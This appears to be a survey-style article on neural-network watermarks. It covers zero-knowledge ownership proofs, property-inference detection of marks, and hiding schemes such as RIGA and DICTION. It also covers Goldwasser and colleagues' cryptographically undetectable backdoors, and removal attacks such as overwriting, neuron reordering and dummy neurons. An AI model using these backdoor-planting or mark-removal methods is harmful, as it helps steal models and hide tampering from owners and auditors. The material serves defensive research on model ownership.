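A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) applies this to the white-box watermark of DeepSigns, for lawsuits in which the owner may have to prove ownership to several parties. The suspect model and the permitted bit error rate are public, while the secret images, the projection matrix and the message remain private.

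The owner's computer runs the usual DeepSigns check inside the proof system, and the proof shows only whether the bit error rate is low enough.

The proof system works with whole numbers, additions and multiplications, so Sheybani and colleagues scaled the decimals up to whole numbers and replaced the sigmoid with a close polynomial approximation. They tested 32-bit marks in the first hidden layer of two small networks on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory.

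| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time setup | 68.4 seconds | 32.4 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45.1 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Data the verifier needs for checking | 16 MB | 35 KB |
| Checking the proof | 29.4 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

The owner makes the proof once, and anyone with the checking data can then verify it without learning the key. A trusted party or the verifier has to carry out the setup.

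The proof requires the owner to already have the suspect's weights, because they are one of its public inputs. Sending triggers to an API still reveals them to the suspect, regardless of what the owner later proves to a court.

The proof also has a gap, because a forged key matches the model too. Sheybani and colleagues assume that the claimant follows the protocol honestly. To guard against a dishonest claimant, the proof would have to refer to a key the claimant registered in advance.

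Later systems for marks in generated text and code move in this direction. In PVMark, the owner publishes a commitment to the secret key before embedding the mark, and each detection comes with a proof that the detector worked correctly. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) presents RoSeMary, which marks program code written by a language model. Its setup fixes the decoder that reads the mark, so the owner cannot switch decoders during a dispute. The proof reveals only whether the extracted signature is close enough to the owner's, and the owner can reuse the signature. These protections assume an honest setup and an arbitrator who follows the protocol.

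The proofs of Sheybani and colleagues cover very small models. Their digit classifier has fewer than 700,000 weights, and they still had to calculate part of its first layer in advance because of memory limits. The largest model that Lu and colleagues marked with BiCoT has about 20,000 times as many weights. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) suggests that the same components could extend to large language models, but presents this only as a possibility. A proof takes more computation if the mark is in a deeper layer, because it has to run more of the network. A mark like that of Uchida and colleagues should take much less computation to prove, because the verifier reads it from the weights of one layer without running the network.

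## Whether a watermark can be detected statistically

The other half of the 2019 claim is that black-box marks are more likely to withstand statistical attacks. In these attacks, a thief has a model's weights but not the watermark key, and so can only compare the weights, or the model's activations on ordinary inputs, with those of unmarked models.

A thief who detects a watermark still has to remove it, but may now know where it is. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020), in *Adam and the Ants*, point out that a thief who can't tell which layer is watermarked has to attack every layer, which does more harm to the model.

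Wang and Kerschbaum treat undetectability, which they call covertness, as useful but not strictly necessary. They define it with a game in which an attacker receives either a marked or an unmarked model, with equal chance, and has to guess which. The mark is covert if no attacker with realistic computing power can be right much more than half the time. A detector with 50% accuracy therefore does no better than chance, while one with 100% accuracy always tells marked models from unmarked ones.

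### How the first white-box mark shows in the weights

Uchida and colleagues wrote that their penalty gives the weights "a certain statistical bias". The owner reads that bias with the key, but in 2019 Wang and Kerschbaum showed that part of it is visible without the key. The standard deviation of a marked layer's weights is higher than usual and grows with the length of the message. An attacker can use this to detect the mark, estimate its length in bits, and overwrite it with another of suitable length.

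The penalty itself causes the extra spread. At the start of embedding, the projections are close to zero, so every yⱼ is close to one half and every bit is about equally wrong. Each bit then pushes the averaged weights by half of its row of the key, with a plus or minus sign depending on the bit. With 256 bits, the push on any one weight is half the sum of 256 random numbers, which is typically 16 times (√256) as large as the push from a single bit. With 64 bits, it would be eight times as large, so a message four times as long moves the weights about twice as far at each early step. These pushes are unrelated to the weights' original values, so they widen the distribution.

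Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González worked this out for plain gradient descent, using a key whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, and leaving out the ordinary loss. While the changes are still small, their result simplifies to:

extra variance ≈ (λkμ)² · B / (4FN)

Here *B* is the number of bits, *k* the number of training steps, μ the learning rate, λ the weight of the penalty, *F* the number of filters and *N* the number of weights in the layer. Embedding a longer message or embedding for more steps widens the distribution, but the effect is smaller in larger layers. To detect a watermark this way, the thief has to know how wide the distribution would have been without one, for example from training a similar model.

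How visible the mark is also depends on the training algorithm. Uchida and colleagues used a form of gradient descent in which weights with larger gradients change more at each step. The distribution of weights stays roughly bell-shaped, so a histogram looks ordinary even when its width has changed. Adam, which is also very common, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so all weights move at a similar speed and the key determines little more than the direction.

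Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González used Adam to embed a 256-bit watermark in FFDNet, an image-denoising network. Over 32,140 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Adam can move a weight by about 0.03. Most weights started close to zero, so their histogram split into two spikes, one on each side of zero. Anyone who plotted the weights would notice this anomaly.

Their remedy is to rotate the weights and gradients with a secret matrix before each step, let Adam update the rotated values, and rotate the result back. Adam's equal steps then apply to mixtures of many weights, so the individual weights no longer move together. This reduced the difference between the marked and original distributions to about the level of ordinary gradient descent. The rotation removes the spikes, but ordinary gradient descent also widens the distribution, so the effect that Wang and Kerschbaum measured can remain.

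An owner can also choose the distribution of the marked weights directly. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) reports variances of 0.000635 for the marked weights and 0.000620 for the unmarked weights in one layer, and 0.000688 and 0.000687 in another. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was between 0.018 and 0.090 in three settings.

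These differences are small, but the evidence adds up over many weights. If the divergence is in natural logarithms, 0.018 per weight adds up to 18 over 1,000 independent weights, which corresponds to odds of tens of millions to one. This assumes the thief knows both distributions and which weights carry the mark. If the thief can't separate the marked weights from the rest of the layer, the difference is much harder to detect.

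### The property inference attack

Looking at a histogram works only if the thief knows what to look for. In a property inference attack, the thief trains a classifier to find the difference. Researchers first used such attacks to learn facts about a network's training data from its weights, and Shafieinejad and colleagues adapted the idea to watermarks. The attack has five steps:

1. The thief trains many models for a task like that of the stolen model. Half are unmarked, and half carry marks that the thief embedded with the suspected scheme and new keys.
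2. The thief extracts the same features from every model, such as the weights of one layer or its activations on ordinary inputs, and labels them "marked" or "unmarked".
3. The thief trains a classifier, the detector, on these labelled features.
4. The thief tests the detector on further models to find out how often it is right.
5. The thief extracts the features from the stolen model and runs the detector on them.

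The order of a layer's units complicates the third step. Two networks can compute the same function with their units in different orders, and a detector that depended on the order would learn irrelevant differences. Wang and Kerschbaum, who train a detector as part of their method for hiding their own mark, sort the weights by size. Shafieinejad and colleagues process each filter with the same small network and add up the results, so the order of the filters has no effect.

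The thief needs suitable training data, knowledge of the embedding method and a lot of computing power. Reda Bellafqira and Gouenou Coatrieux, who designed *DICTION*, cite 14 days as the time needed to train one ResNet-50, a mid-sized image classifier, on ImageNet with a single older graphics processor. At that speed, training 2,048 models would take about 78 years. Newer hardware is much faster, but a thief who can train a thousand models as good as the stolen one has little reason to steal it.

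The attack is more realistic if the thief can use stand-in models that take less computation to train, or can make marked and unmarked versions by fine-tuning one public model. Fine-tuning would suit a thief who has stolen a language model, since owners usually mark these the same way. But the published tests by Wang and Kerschbaum, Bellafqira and Coatrieux, and Shafieinejad and colleagues all used classifiers.

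### RIGA: training the mark against a detector

Wang and Kerschbaum's own scheme, RIGA, trains the model to evade a watermark detector during embedding. The method comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake examples while another learns to recognise them. In RIGA, the marked model takes the place of the first network, and its weights take the place of the fake examples.

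The owner first trains 500 unmarked models and takes from each the weights of the layer that will carry the mark. Embedding then alternates between two kinds of step. In one, the detector *D* learns to output 1 for the unmarked models' weights and 0 for those of the model being marked. In the other, the model trains on this loss:

E = E₀ + λ₁·E_wm − λ₂·ln D(w)

E₀ is the ordinary loss, E_wm penalises a wrong message, and −ln D(w) penalises weights that look marked. This last term is 0.11 if the detector outputs 0.9, meaning that it classifies the weights as unmarked, and 2.3 if it outputs 0.1. Wang and Kerschbaum set λ₁ to 0.01 and λ₂ to 0.1. The two kinds of step continue until the model is accurate and the detector gives similar outputs for marked and unmarked weights.

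The last term is a substitute for the earth mover's distance, which is too hard to compute. This distance is the smallest total shift in weights that would turn the marked distribution into the unmarked one. The owner can also add the term to DeepSigns and the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, because it doesn't depend on how the message is embedded.

RIGA also replaces Uchida and colleagues' fixed random matrix with a three-layer extractor network, which the owner trains together with the model and keeps as part of the key. Such a network could learn to output the owner's message for any input, so the owner also trains it to output random messages for the weights of the unmarked models.

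Because the extractor adapts to the model, the length of the message no longer depends only on the number of weights. Wang and Kerschbaum embedded either 256 bits or a 128 × 128-pixel colour logo. They also simulated two owners embedding the same logo in identically designed networks, and one owner's extractor recovered only an extremely blurred picture from the other's model. A thief could still train an extractor on the finished model, so the owner has to register the key in advance, as with other schemes.

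They tested RIGA on three tasks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task | Network | Without a mark | With 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet, a small classifier | 97.92% | 97.80% |
| Gender in photographs of faces | Inception-v3, a large classifier | 95.05% | 96.15% |
| Sentiment of food reviews | A network that reads text in sequence | 83.89% | 83.33% |

The detection test used property inference on Uchida and colleagues' scheme, DeepSigns and RIGA, each with and without the hiding term. Each detector was trained on 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked models and tested on 100 of each.

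On the digit classifiers without hiding, the detector exceeded 95% accuracy after ten passes through its training data. DeepSigns was the hardest to detect, though Wang and Kerschbaum still report over 90% accuracy. With hiding, detection accuracy rarely rose above 60% for any of the three schemes. Results on the other two tasks were similar.

DeepSigns changed the distribution of the weights least of the three schemes, but the detector still found its watermark. A trained classifier can therefore pick up patterns that a person looking at a histogram would miss, so similar histograms are limited evidence that a watermark can't be detected.

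The test deliberately favored the attacker, who knew the training data, the exact architecture and which features carried the mark. For DeepSigns, by Wang and Kerschbaum's definition, those features include the owner's secret images. A real thief would not have these images, so the figure of over 90% probably overstates the danger to DeepSigns. Favoring the attacker strengthens the result for the hidden marks, because a mark that this attacker cannot detect should also go undetected by a weaker one.

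A detector that guessed would reach 60% on 200 test models only about 0.3% of the time, so a score of 60% is not quite the same as guessing. An occasional peak over many rounds of training is weak evidence, but a faint trace of the watermark may remain. RIGA trains against a simple three-layer detector, and a stronger one might still find a watermark that this detector misses.

Wang and Kerschbaum also tested RIGA against the overwriting attack that had worked on Uchida and colleagues' 2017 scheme. The attacker again knew the training data and the marked layer, and lacked only the extractor. Embedding a new mark of 256 or 512 bits erased Uchida and colleagues' mark but left the owner's message intact in all three RIGA models, with a bit error rate of zero. Wang and Kerschbaum attribute the difference to the key. Uchida and colleagues use a random matrix, and a new one is likely to resemble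 the owner's for some of the bits, so the new mark flips them. RIGA uses a trained network as its extractor, and a newly trained one is very unlikely to resemble the owner's.

### DICTION: marking the response to noise

Bellafqira and Coatrieux object that hiding a watermark with RIGA takes a lot of computation, because the owner first needs hundreds of unmarked models. At 14 days each, training 500 models would take 19 years on one processor. Training the model, the extractor and the detector together is also difficult, since all three have to converge at the same time.

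DICTION does not use the detector. Like DeepSigns, it marks the activations of a hidden layer, but its secret inputs are images of random noise instead of training images. DeepSigns requires a few images of a class to produce unusual activations while the rest of the class behaves normally, and this conflict can leave a trace. In DICTION, the network's behaviour on real images only has to satisfy the ordinary loss. The owner also trains an extractor network that outputs the owner's message from the marked model's activations and a random message from the original model's. To verify the mark, the owner can generate as many noise images as needed.

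For their detection test, Bellafqira and Coatrieux trained 700 marked and 700 unmarked digit classifiers and assumed an attacker who knew the data, the architecture and the marked features. The detector's accuracy never exceeded 60% on the models it trained on and was about 50%, the same as guessing, on 200 new models. They tested only the small LeNet network because the attack takes so much computation.

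This is a good result for DICTION, but weaker evidence than RIGA's. Wang and Kerschbaum first showed that their detector could find unhidden marks, so its failure on hidden ones is evidence that the hiding worked. Bellafqira and Coatrieux don't report testing their detector on a scheme that it should have caught. Their detector couldn't learn even its own training examples, which may mean that the mark was well hidden or that the detector was poor.

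### Detecting a trigger set

A trigger-set watermark has no marked layer for a thief to inspect, because the owner changes only the training data and any of the network's weights can help to memorise the wrong labels. Shafieinejad and colleagues compared several kinds of features to detect the watermark before choosing the activations in the last convolutional layer.

Their detection experiment used models with abstract pictures as triggers. The attacker trained ten marked and ten unmarked models, ran 10,000 ordinary test pictures through each, and sorted the resulting activations into ten groups by class. The attacker then repeatedly drew 100 activations at random from each group, which produced 100 sets per model and 2,000 in all. These sets were the training examples for the detector.

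The attacker never used the triggers. The assumption is that memorising them also changes how the network processes ordinary pictures.

Shafieinejad and colleagues trained a detector on models for one dataset and tested it on models for ten others. The eleven datasets were CIFAR-10 and ten groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Over the 110 pairs of training and test datasets, the detector was right 74% of the time on average, with a range of 60% to 87%, which is clearly better than guessing. An attacker can therefore learn to spot a trigger set from only 20 models, without the owner's data.

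The attack is right 74% of the time, so it misclassifies about one model in four. This doesn't support the statement in the paper's introduction that the attack "fully distinguishes" marked networks from unmarked ones. The result also fits poorly with the paper's formal definition of a successful detector, which may be wrong only a small share of the time.

The phrase better fits the first version of the paper, from June 2019. In it, Shafieinejad and colleagues reported perfect detection on classifiers of handwritten digits when the triggers were pictures with an added logo or added noise. They trained the logo detector on 294 models and tested it on 33, while the noise experiment used 113 models. The detector's inputs were the first layer's weights, biases and average activations. This version gave no figure for abstract pictures. The later version gives figures only for abstract pictures,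 and these are much less impressive.

Perfect detection on 33 models is strong but not conclusive evidence, since a detector with a true success rate of 91% would get all 33 right about one time in 20. The kind of trigger probably matters too, because early layers respond to local patterns such as a logo, while abstract pictures share no pattern and may leave a more scattered trace. The logo experiments in the later version also marked 10% of the training data, far more than the 100 abstract pictures used by Adi and colleagues.

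A thief can also search for the trigger. Shafieinejad and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse, a defence against hostile backdoors. It looks for a small change of pixels that makes a network give the same answer for many different pictures. If one exists, the network probably has a backdoor. This can expose triggers such as a logo in a corner, but not abstract pictures or noise that covers the whole image. Some other defences watch for triggers while the model is in use, so they don't help a thief until the owner sends one.

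### What the two sets of results can and cannot settle

Detectors found unhidden white-box marks more than 90% of the time and abstract-picture triggers only 74% of the time. This is weak evidence for the 2019 claim, because the experiments differ in almost everything besides the type of watermark.

| Test | Mark | Models for training the detector | Attacker knew the target's training data | Success |
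|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kerschbaum | Three white-box schemes, not hidden | 2,048 | Yes | Over 90% |
| Wang and Kerschbaum | The same schemes, hidden | 2,048 | Yes | Rarely over 60% |
| *DICTION* | Activations on noise pictures | 1,400 | Yes | About 50% |
| Shafieinejad and colleagues, later version | Abstract-picture triggers | 20 | No | 74% on average |

The white-box detectors were trained on 70 to 100 times as many models, all for the target's own task, and directly examined the features that held the mark. The detector for abstract pictures had none of these advantages. It might do much better than 74% if it were trained on 2,000 models for the target's task, and a white-box detector trained on 20 models for a different task might do much worse than 90%.

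Even the success rates may not measure the same thing. Wang and Kerschbaum count how many test models the detector judges correctly. Shafieinejad and colleagues train on 100 sets of activations from each model and don't say whether the 74% counts models or sets. If it counts sets, an attacker might be right more often by taking a majority vote over all the sets from one model, but the gain would be limited because those sets share the model's peculiarities.

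None of these papers tested both kinds of watermark in the same networks with the same detector and budget. Their results point slightly against the claim. Detection of the hidden white-box marks was close to 50% under a strong attack, while a weak attack found the trigger set 74% of the time.

There is still a reasonable argument for the claim. A penalty like that of Uchida and colleagues acts on a known layer in a known way, so an attacker can calculate the trace it should leave and look for it. No formula predicts how a trigger set will affect particular weights, which makes the attacker's work harder. But a property inference attack doesn't need a formula, because its detector learns the trace from examples.

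An owner could also try to hide a black-box mark. RIGA adds a term to the training loss that penalises weights that look marked, and an owner who trains a model on a trigger set could add the same term. Wang and Kerschbaum tested it only on white-box schemes, so whether the triggers would survive is an open question. How detectable a mark is therefore seems to depend more on whether the owner tried to hide it than on how the verifier reads it.

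### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Tests with particular detectors can't rule out a better detector, but a proof can if it rests on a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Such proofs exist for backdoors, which include trigger sets. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two kinds, one against an examiner with query access and one against an examiner with weight access.

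The construction for query access works for any model. Like the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, it checks each input for a secret code, in this case a digital signature, and changes the answer only if the signature is valid. To find an input on which the original and modified models differ, an examiner would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a watermark of this type, with the signature check running beside the network. The mark is independent of the network's weights, so fine-tuning does not weaken it. The proof that nobody can detect the mark assumes that everyone except the owner and an auditor has only query access, so it does not cover a statistical attacker, who by definition has the weights. A thief who steals the whole system could notice the separate signature check and delete it.

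The result for weight access is the relevant one, but it covers a narrow class of models. In learning over random features, a network's first stage consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the stage after it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers alone, while using the prescribed data and training algorithm. Even an examiner with the architecture, the weights and the training data can't distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

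So a black-box mark that no statistical attack can detect is possible in principle, but this doesn't give black-box marks an advantage. The secret in this construction is a hidden regularity in the random numbers used as weights. An owner who knew the secret could presumably recognise it by inspecting the weights, and would then have an undetectable white-box mark as well.

The proof also doesn't cover the deep networks in the detection experiments, which learn their features during training. Ordinary trigger sets, which owners plant through the training data, have no comparable proof. Security researchers call this method poisoning when an attacker uses it, and an October 2026 paper is titled *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

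An undetectable watermark can still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and three other researchers, 2025) studies how to remove backdoors without detecting them first. A thief with such a method can apply it to every stolen model, whether or not it carries a watermark.

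## How white-box watermarks are removed, and how well they resist

A thief with weight access can change a stolen model before anyone inspects it. According to Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022) in *And Then There Were None*, a good removal attack should preserve the model's performance, require neither the owner's training data nor any knowledge of the watermarking method, and use far less computation than training a new model. The older attacks on white-box watermarks all fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

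### Fine-tuning and pruning

Many thieves would fine-tune a stolen model anyway, to adapt it to their own task. They need some suitable data and computing power, and they train with the ordinary loss, without the owner's watermarking penalty.

The mark of Uchida and colleagues usually survives fine-tuning because the training does not depend on the key. As calculated earlier, changing each averaged weight by about 1/576 raises a projection by 1 if every change has the right sign. If fine-tuning changes the weights by the same amount but with signs unrelated to the key, most of the effects cancel, and the projection typically moves by only 1/24 (24 is the square root of 576). Averaging the filters also helps, because unrelated changes in different filters partly cancel.

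Yao and colleagues tested this on image classifiers carrying a 256-bit mark of this kind. They replaced the final layer, which outputs the classes, and trained the whole network on a different dataset for up to 100 passes. Every bit survived when they moved a network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. In the other direction, 92.2% of the bits (236 of 256) survived in AlexNet and 97.3% in ResNet-18. A verifier with a key registered in advance needs only 167 of the 256 bits.

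A thief who knows which layer carries the mark can train only that layer and the final one. In ResNet-18, this reduced the matching bits to 70.3%, or 180 of 256, which is still enough to pass verification. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 50.0%, compared with 72.5% when the whole network was trained.

Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, normally to make a network smaller. If the thief zeroes weights at random, each projection loses a similar share of its terms, so it shrinks but tends to keep its sign. Yao and colleagues pruned the marked layer this way and found that the scheme of Uchida and colleagues resisted strongly. The Yao group's own scheme, NeuralMark, also averages weights. With 80% of the layer's weights at zero, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from about 76% to 9.9%, but 99.2% of NeuralMark's bits still matched. In a version without averaging, only 69.9% matched.

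Random pruning reduces accuracy more than the usual practice of removing the smallest weights, so these tests overstate how much accuracy a thief would lose. But the smallest weights also contribute least to the projections, so removing them should do little harm to the watermark. The 2022 paper by Yan and colleagues lists nine white-box schemes published between 2017 and 2022, none of which had been defeated by pruning or fine-tuning.

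### Overwriting with a second mark

In an overwriting attack, the thief embeds a new mark using the owner's method. The thief must know the method, and preferably the marked layer, and must have data to keep the model accurate. Wang and Kerschbaum showed in 2019 that this attack works against the scheme of Uchida and colleagues.

The thief draws a new random key, and training moves the averaged weights along its rows. These rows are independent of the owner's, but two random rows of 576 numbers are almost never exactly perpendicular. Their dot product is typically about 24 in size, with either sign, whereas the dot product of a row with itself is about 576. Moving one of the thief's projections by 1 therefore moves each of the owner's by about 1/24.

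The disturbance from a single bit would be harmless, but the thief embeds 256 bits. Because the disturbances have random signs, they add up to about 16 times the size of one. This moves each of the owner's projections roughly two thirds as far as embedding a new bit moves that bit's own projection. Projections near zero flip first. If the thief embeds the new bits more strongly, more of the owner's projections flip, until the extracted message is close to random.

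Yao and colleagues tested how large λ, the weight of the thief's penalty, must be to overwrite a mark of the kind Uchida and colleagues designed. They gave the thief the original training data and the location of the marked layer. When the thief's λ was 100 times the owner's, the mark still kept at least 92% of its bits. At 1,000 times, it kept 53.9%, which is close to chance, while the model's accuracy stayed fairly stable. The mark is therefore harder to overwrite than the 2019 result might suggest, but a thief can still overwrite it by raising λ far enough.

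NeuralMark defends its watermark by making the owner and the thief use different weights. The owner hashes the key to get the message, then uses the message to filter the layer's weights. The owner repeats the message along the list of weights, keeps the weights that line up with a 1, and does the same with the shortened list.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with 16 weights. In the first round, an owner with the message 1010 keeps weights 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and a thief with the message 0110 keeps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15, so they share four. After a second round, the owner has 1, 5, 9 and 13, the thief has 3, 6, 11 and 14, and they share none. Yao and colleagues used four rounds on the image classifiers in their experiments, which should leave about one in 16 of the owner's weights in the thief's selection.

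With this filter, NeuralMark kept 100% of its bits even when the thief's λ was 1,000 times the owner's. A higher learning rate did more damage, because it moves all the weights faster, including those the thief's key doesn't select. The table gives the results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 that the thief then retrained on CIFAR-100.

| Thief's learning rate | NeuralMark bits that still match | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
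|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99.6% | 71.0% |
| 0.01 | 96.5% | 69.1% |
| 0.1 | 60.5% | 51.9% |

A learning rate of 0.01 lowered accuracy by about two points and left 92.2% of the watermark bits intact. That is 236 bits, only ten more than the 226 that NeuralMark requires. Yao and colleagues tested no rate between 0.01 and 0.1, so a thief might find one that defeats the mark with a smaller loss of accuracy than the last row suggests. The high requirement protects against forged keys, but it makes such an attack easier because a real mark can lose fewer bits before it fails.

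Raising the number of filtering rounds from four to six increased the share of surviving bits from 92.2% to 94.9%, but eight rounds reduced it to 89.8%. Each round leaves fewer weights to average, which makes the watermark more sensitive to ordinary training.

RIGA also survived overwriting in its designers' tests. According to Yan and colleagues, the passport schemes usually prevent a thief from embedding a second message this way. Other later schemes are still vulnerable. Yao and colleagues also attacked greedy residuals, a 2021 scheme that reads its message from the larger weights, and a 2024 scheme that takes a majority vote over several noisy readings. Greedy residuals kept only about half of its bits, no better than chance, at overwriting strengths where the mark of Uchida and colleagues still kept over 90%. The 2024 scheme kept 59.4% when the thief's λ was 1,000 times the owner's.

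### Reordering, rescaling and flipping neurons

A thief can also change the weights without changing what the network computes. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, A and B:

A = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), B = max(0, x₁ + x₂), output = A + 2B

The owner lists the neurons' incoming weights in order as *w* = (2, −1, 1, 1) and reads two bits with the key rows (1, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1, 0). The projections are 1 and −1, so the message is 10.

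Suppose the thief swaps the two neurons, along with the weights that connect them to the output. The network still adds the same two numbers in a different order, but the verifier reads *w* as (1, 1, 2, −1). The thief could instead multiply B's incoming weights by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4. B's activation becomes four times as large but counts a quarter as much, so the output stays the same.

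| Version | Weights in order | Output for the input (1, 1) | Projections | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1, 1, 1) | 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 | 1, −1 | 10 |
| Neurons swapped | (1, 1, 2, −1) | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 | −1, 1 | 01 |
| B rescaled by 4 | (2, −1, 4, 4) | 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 | −5, 2 | 01 |

Either change flips both bits in this example. With a long message and random changes, about half of the bits would be wrong. Averaging the filters does not prevent this, because the thief can instead reorder the filters in the layer before the marked one.

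Many networks normalise each neuron's sum by subtracting a mean, dividing by a measure of spread, and multiplying by a scale factor. This allows a third change, in which the thief reverses the signs of a neuron's weights, mean and scale factor. The reversals cancel, so the neuron's output stays the same.

Yan and colleagues applied all three changes at random to every layer of networks watermarked with nine published schemes. The attack takes only a few matrix multiplications, and the thief doesn't need data, training or knowledge of whether the model is watermarked. The changes did not affect the networks' performance. The table shows the share of message bits read wrongly for six of the schemes.

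| Scheme | What the verifier reads | Rescaling only | Reordering only | Sign flips only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | Projected weights | 46.9% | 54.4% | 66.3% | 50.6% |
| RIGA | Weights, through a trained network | 44.2% | 33.7% | 52.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSigns | Projected activations | 47.5% | 51.9% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Passports | Signs of scale factors | 48.3% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 52.2% |
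| Greedy residuals | Signs of averages of the larger weights | 2.7% | 47.7% | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| Lottery verification | Pattern of zeros in a pruned network | 0% | 48.4% | 0% | 48.4% |

Rescaling a weight by a positive number changes neither its sign nor whether it is zero, so the last two schemes resisted it almost completely. Reordering damaged all six schemes. The other three schemes, which protect image generators, image-captioning networks and classifiers with another kind of passport, ended with error rates between 51% and 53%.

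The attack on the passports of Fan and colleagues scrambled the message and also cut the network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the owner's private passport from 67.9% to 0.3%. Accuracy for ordinary users stayed at 67.9%, but the real owner would fail the accuracy test that the scheme relies on. Yan and colleagues also point out that a thief can choose the sign flips so that the scale factors spell out the thief's own message.

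One proposed defense is to sort the weights before computing the penalty, which would make their order irrelevant but would not protect against rescaling or sign flips. NeuralMark also seems vulnerable to reordering, because its filter selects weights by position. Yao and colleagues considered only forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning, so they did not measure its resistance to reordering.

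### Adding neurons that do nothing

Reordering and rescaling do not change a network's shape. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) added *dummy neurons*, which change the network's structure but never its output. The small network above can show how each of the three kinds of dummy neuron works.

- **Zero neurons.** The thief adds a neuron C with any incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 0, so C never affects the output.
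- **Cancelling groups.** The thief adds two neurons with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 3 and −3, so their contributions cancel.
- **Split neurons.** The thief replaces B with two copies of itself whose outgoing weights are 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the original 2.

Even one extra neuron can leave the verifier with six incoming weights where the key needs four, so the calculation can't run as designed. A verifier could easily spot extra neurons whose weights are all zero, so the other two kinds of extra neuron are better disguised. The thief can also rescale the new neurons to match the spread of the ordinary weights, shuffle them in among the others, and enlarge the filters.

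Yan and colleagues again tested their attack, which adds dummy neurons to the model, on nine schemes. Verification did no better than chance on any of them, and the model's performance did not drop. They also tried to undo the attack by finding and deleting the dummy neurons, but this recovered the watermark only when the defender had the original watermarked model to compare with.

### Restoring the structure

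A reply came in March 2026. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, observe that dummy neurons have to be redundant, because otherwise they would change the output, and that this redundancy gives them away. Their method, CANON, works in four steps:

1. It runs a small set of synthetic or public inputs through the suspect model and records when each neuron is active and how strongly.
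2. It groups neurons that are active on the same inputs, and keeps only groups whose activations are proportional to one another.
3. It adds up each group's outgoing weights, adjusted for scale. If the total is zero for every later layer that uses the group, it deletes the group. Otherwise, it merges the group into one neuron.
4. It rewrites all the later layers to fit the smaller structure.

In the small network, the two copies of B always have equal activations, and their outgoing weights of 0.5 and 1.5 add up to 2, so CANON would merge them and recover B. Merging is harder in modern networks, where one layer's output may feed several others or join the output of a separate branch, because CANON has to change all the connected layers consistently.

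Jiang and colleagues tested nine marking schemes on four image classifiers, mostly with handwritten digits. They attacked the models with each kind of dummy neuron and with mixtures of them, adding random reordering and rescaling. Under attack, the share of matching bits ranged from 38% to 63%. Recovery with CANON returned it to its exact pre-attack value, between 91% and 100%, without changing accuracy. This typically took about ten seconds and usually well under a minute. CANON did not change the structure of models without dummy neurons.

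This complete recovery requires the owner's clean model, the marked version from before the theft. CANON can remove the dummy neurons without that model, but the remaining neurons may be in a different order and on a different scale. To match them, the verifier compares each neuron's incoming weights with those in the clean model and pairs the neurons whose weights are closest.

Jiang and colleagues also report results without this comparison. For eight of the nine schemes, only 33% to 61% of the bits matched, no better than under attack. The exception was RIGA, at 90% to 99%, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 result that reordering and rescaling each spoil its message. More of the watermarks could be recovered when the attack added dummy neurons without deliberate reordering or rescaling. The watermark of Uchida and colleagues was fully recovered after the addition of zero neurons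 and cancelling groups, but only 58% of its bits matched after neuron splitting.

An owner normally keeps a copy of the clean model, so requiring it is a small burden. But comparing against it makes the watermark's message almost unnecessary. In the ResNet-18 tests, the paired weights agreed to four decimal places, and such agreement across a whole layer is far stronger evidence of copying than a 128-bit message. The comparison doesn't show who copied whom, though, so the owner would still need a dated commitment to the clean model or the key.

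The attack Jiang and colleagues studied also preserves the network's function exactly. A thief could add dummy neurons and then fine-tune, so that the copies drift apart and the groups no longer cancel. CANON tolerates small differences, but these tests did not include that combination. They also did not cover language models, and CANON does not carry its changes through attention layers, which are central to those models.

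Dummy neurons hide a white-box mark without destroying it, provided that the thief does nothing else and the owner has kept the original model to compare against. The same comparison should also let the owner undo plain reordering and rescaling, because these changes are reversible and the weights are still the owner's.

### Why extraction leaves the mark behind

Model extraction is different, because the copy contains none of the owner's weights. Only the original's answers pass from one model to the other.

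If a marked and an unmarked version of a model give the same answer to every input, a thief who queries either one collects the same training data. The mark therefore cannot affect the copy trained on that data. With a randomly drawn key, the copy will match about half of the message bits, as an unrelated model would.

The copy may also have a different design, with no layer that fits the key. Even if the design is the same, its neurons don't correspond to those in the original, so the kind of comparison Jiang and colleagues use cannot pair them. Embedding the mark more strongly or spreading it over more weights does not help.

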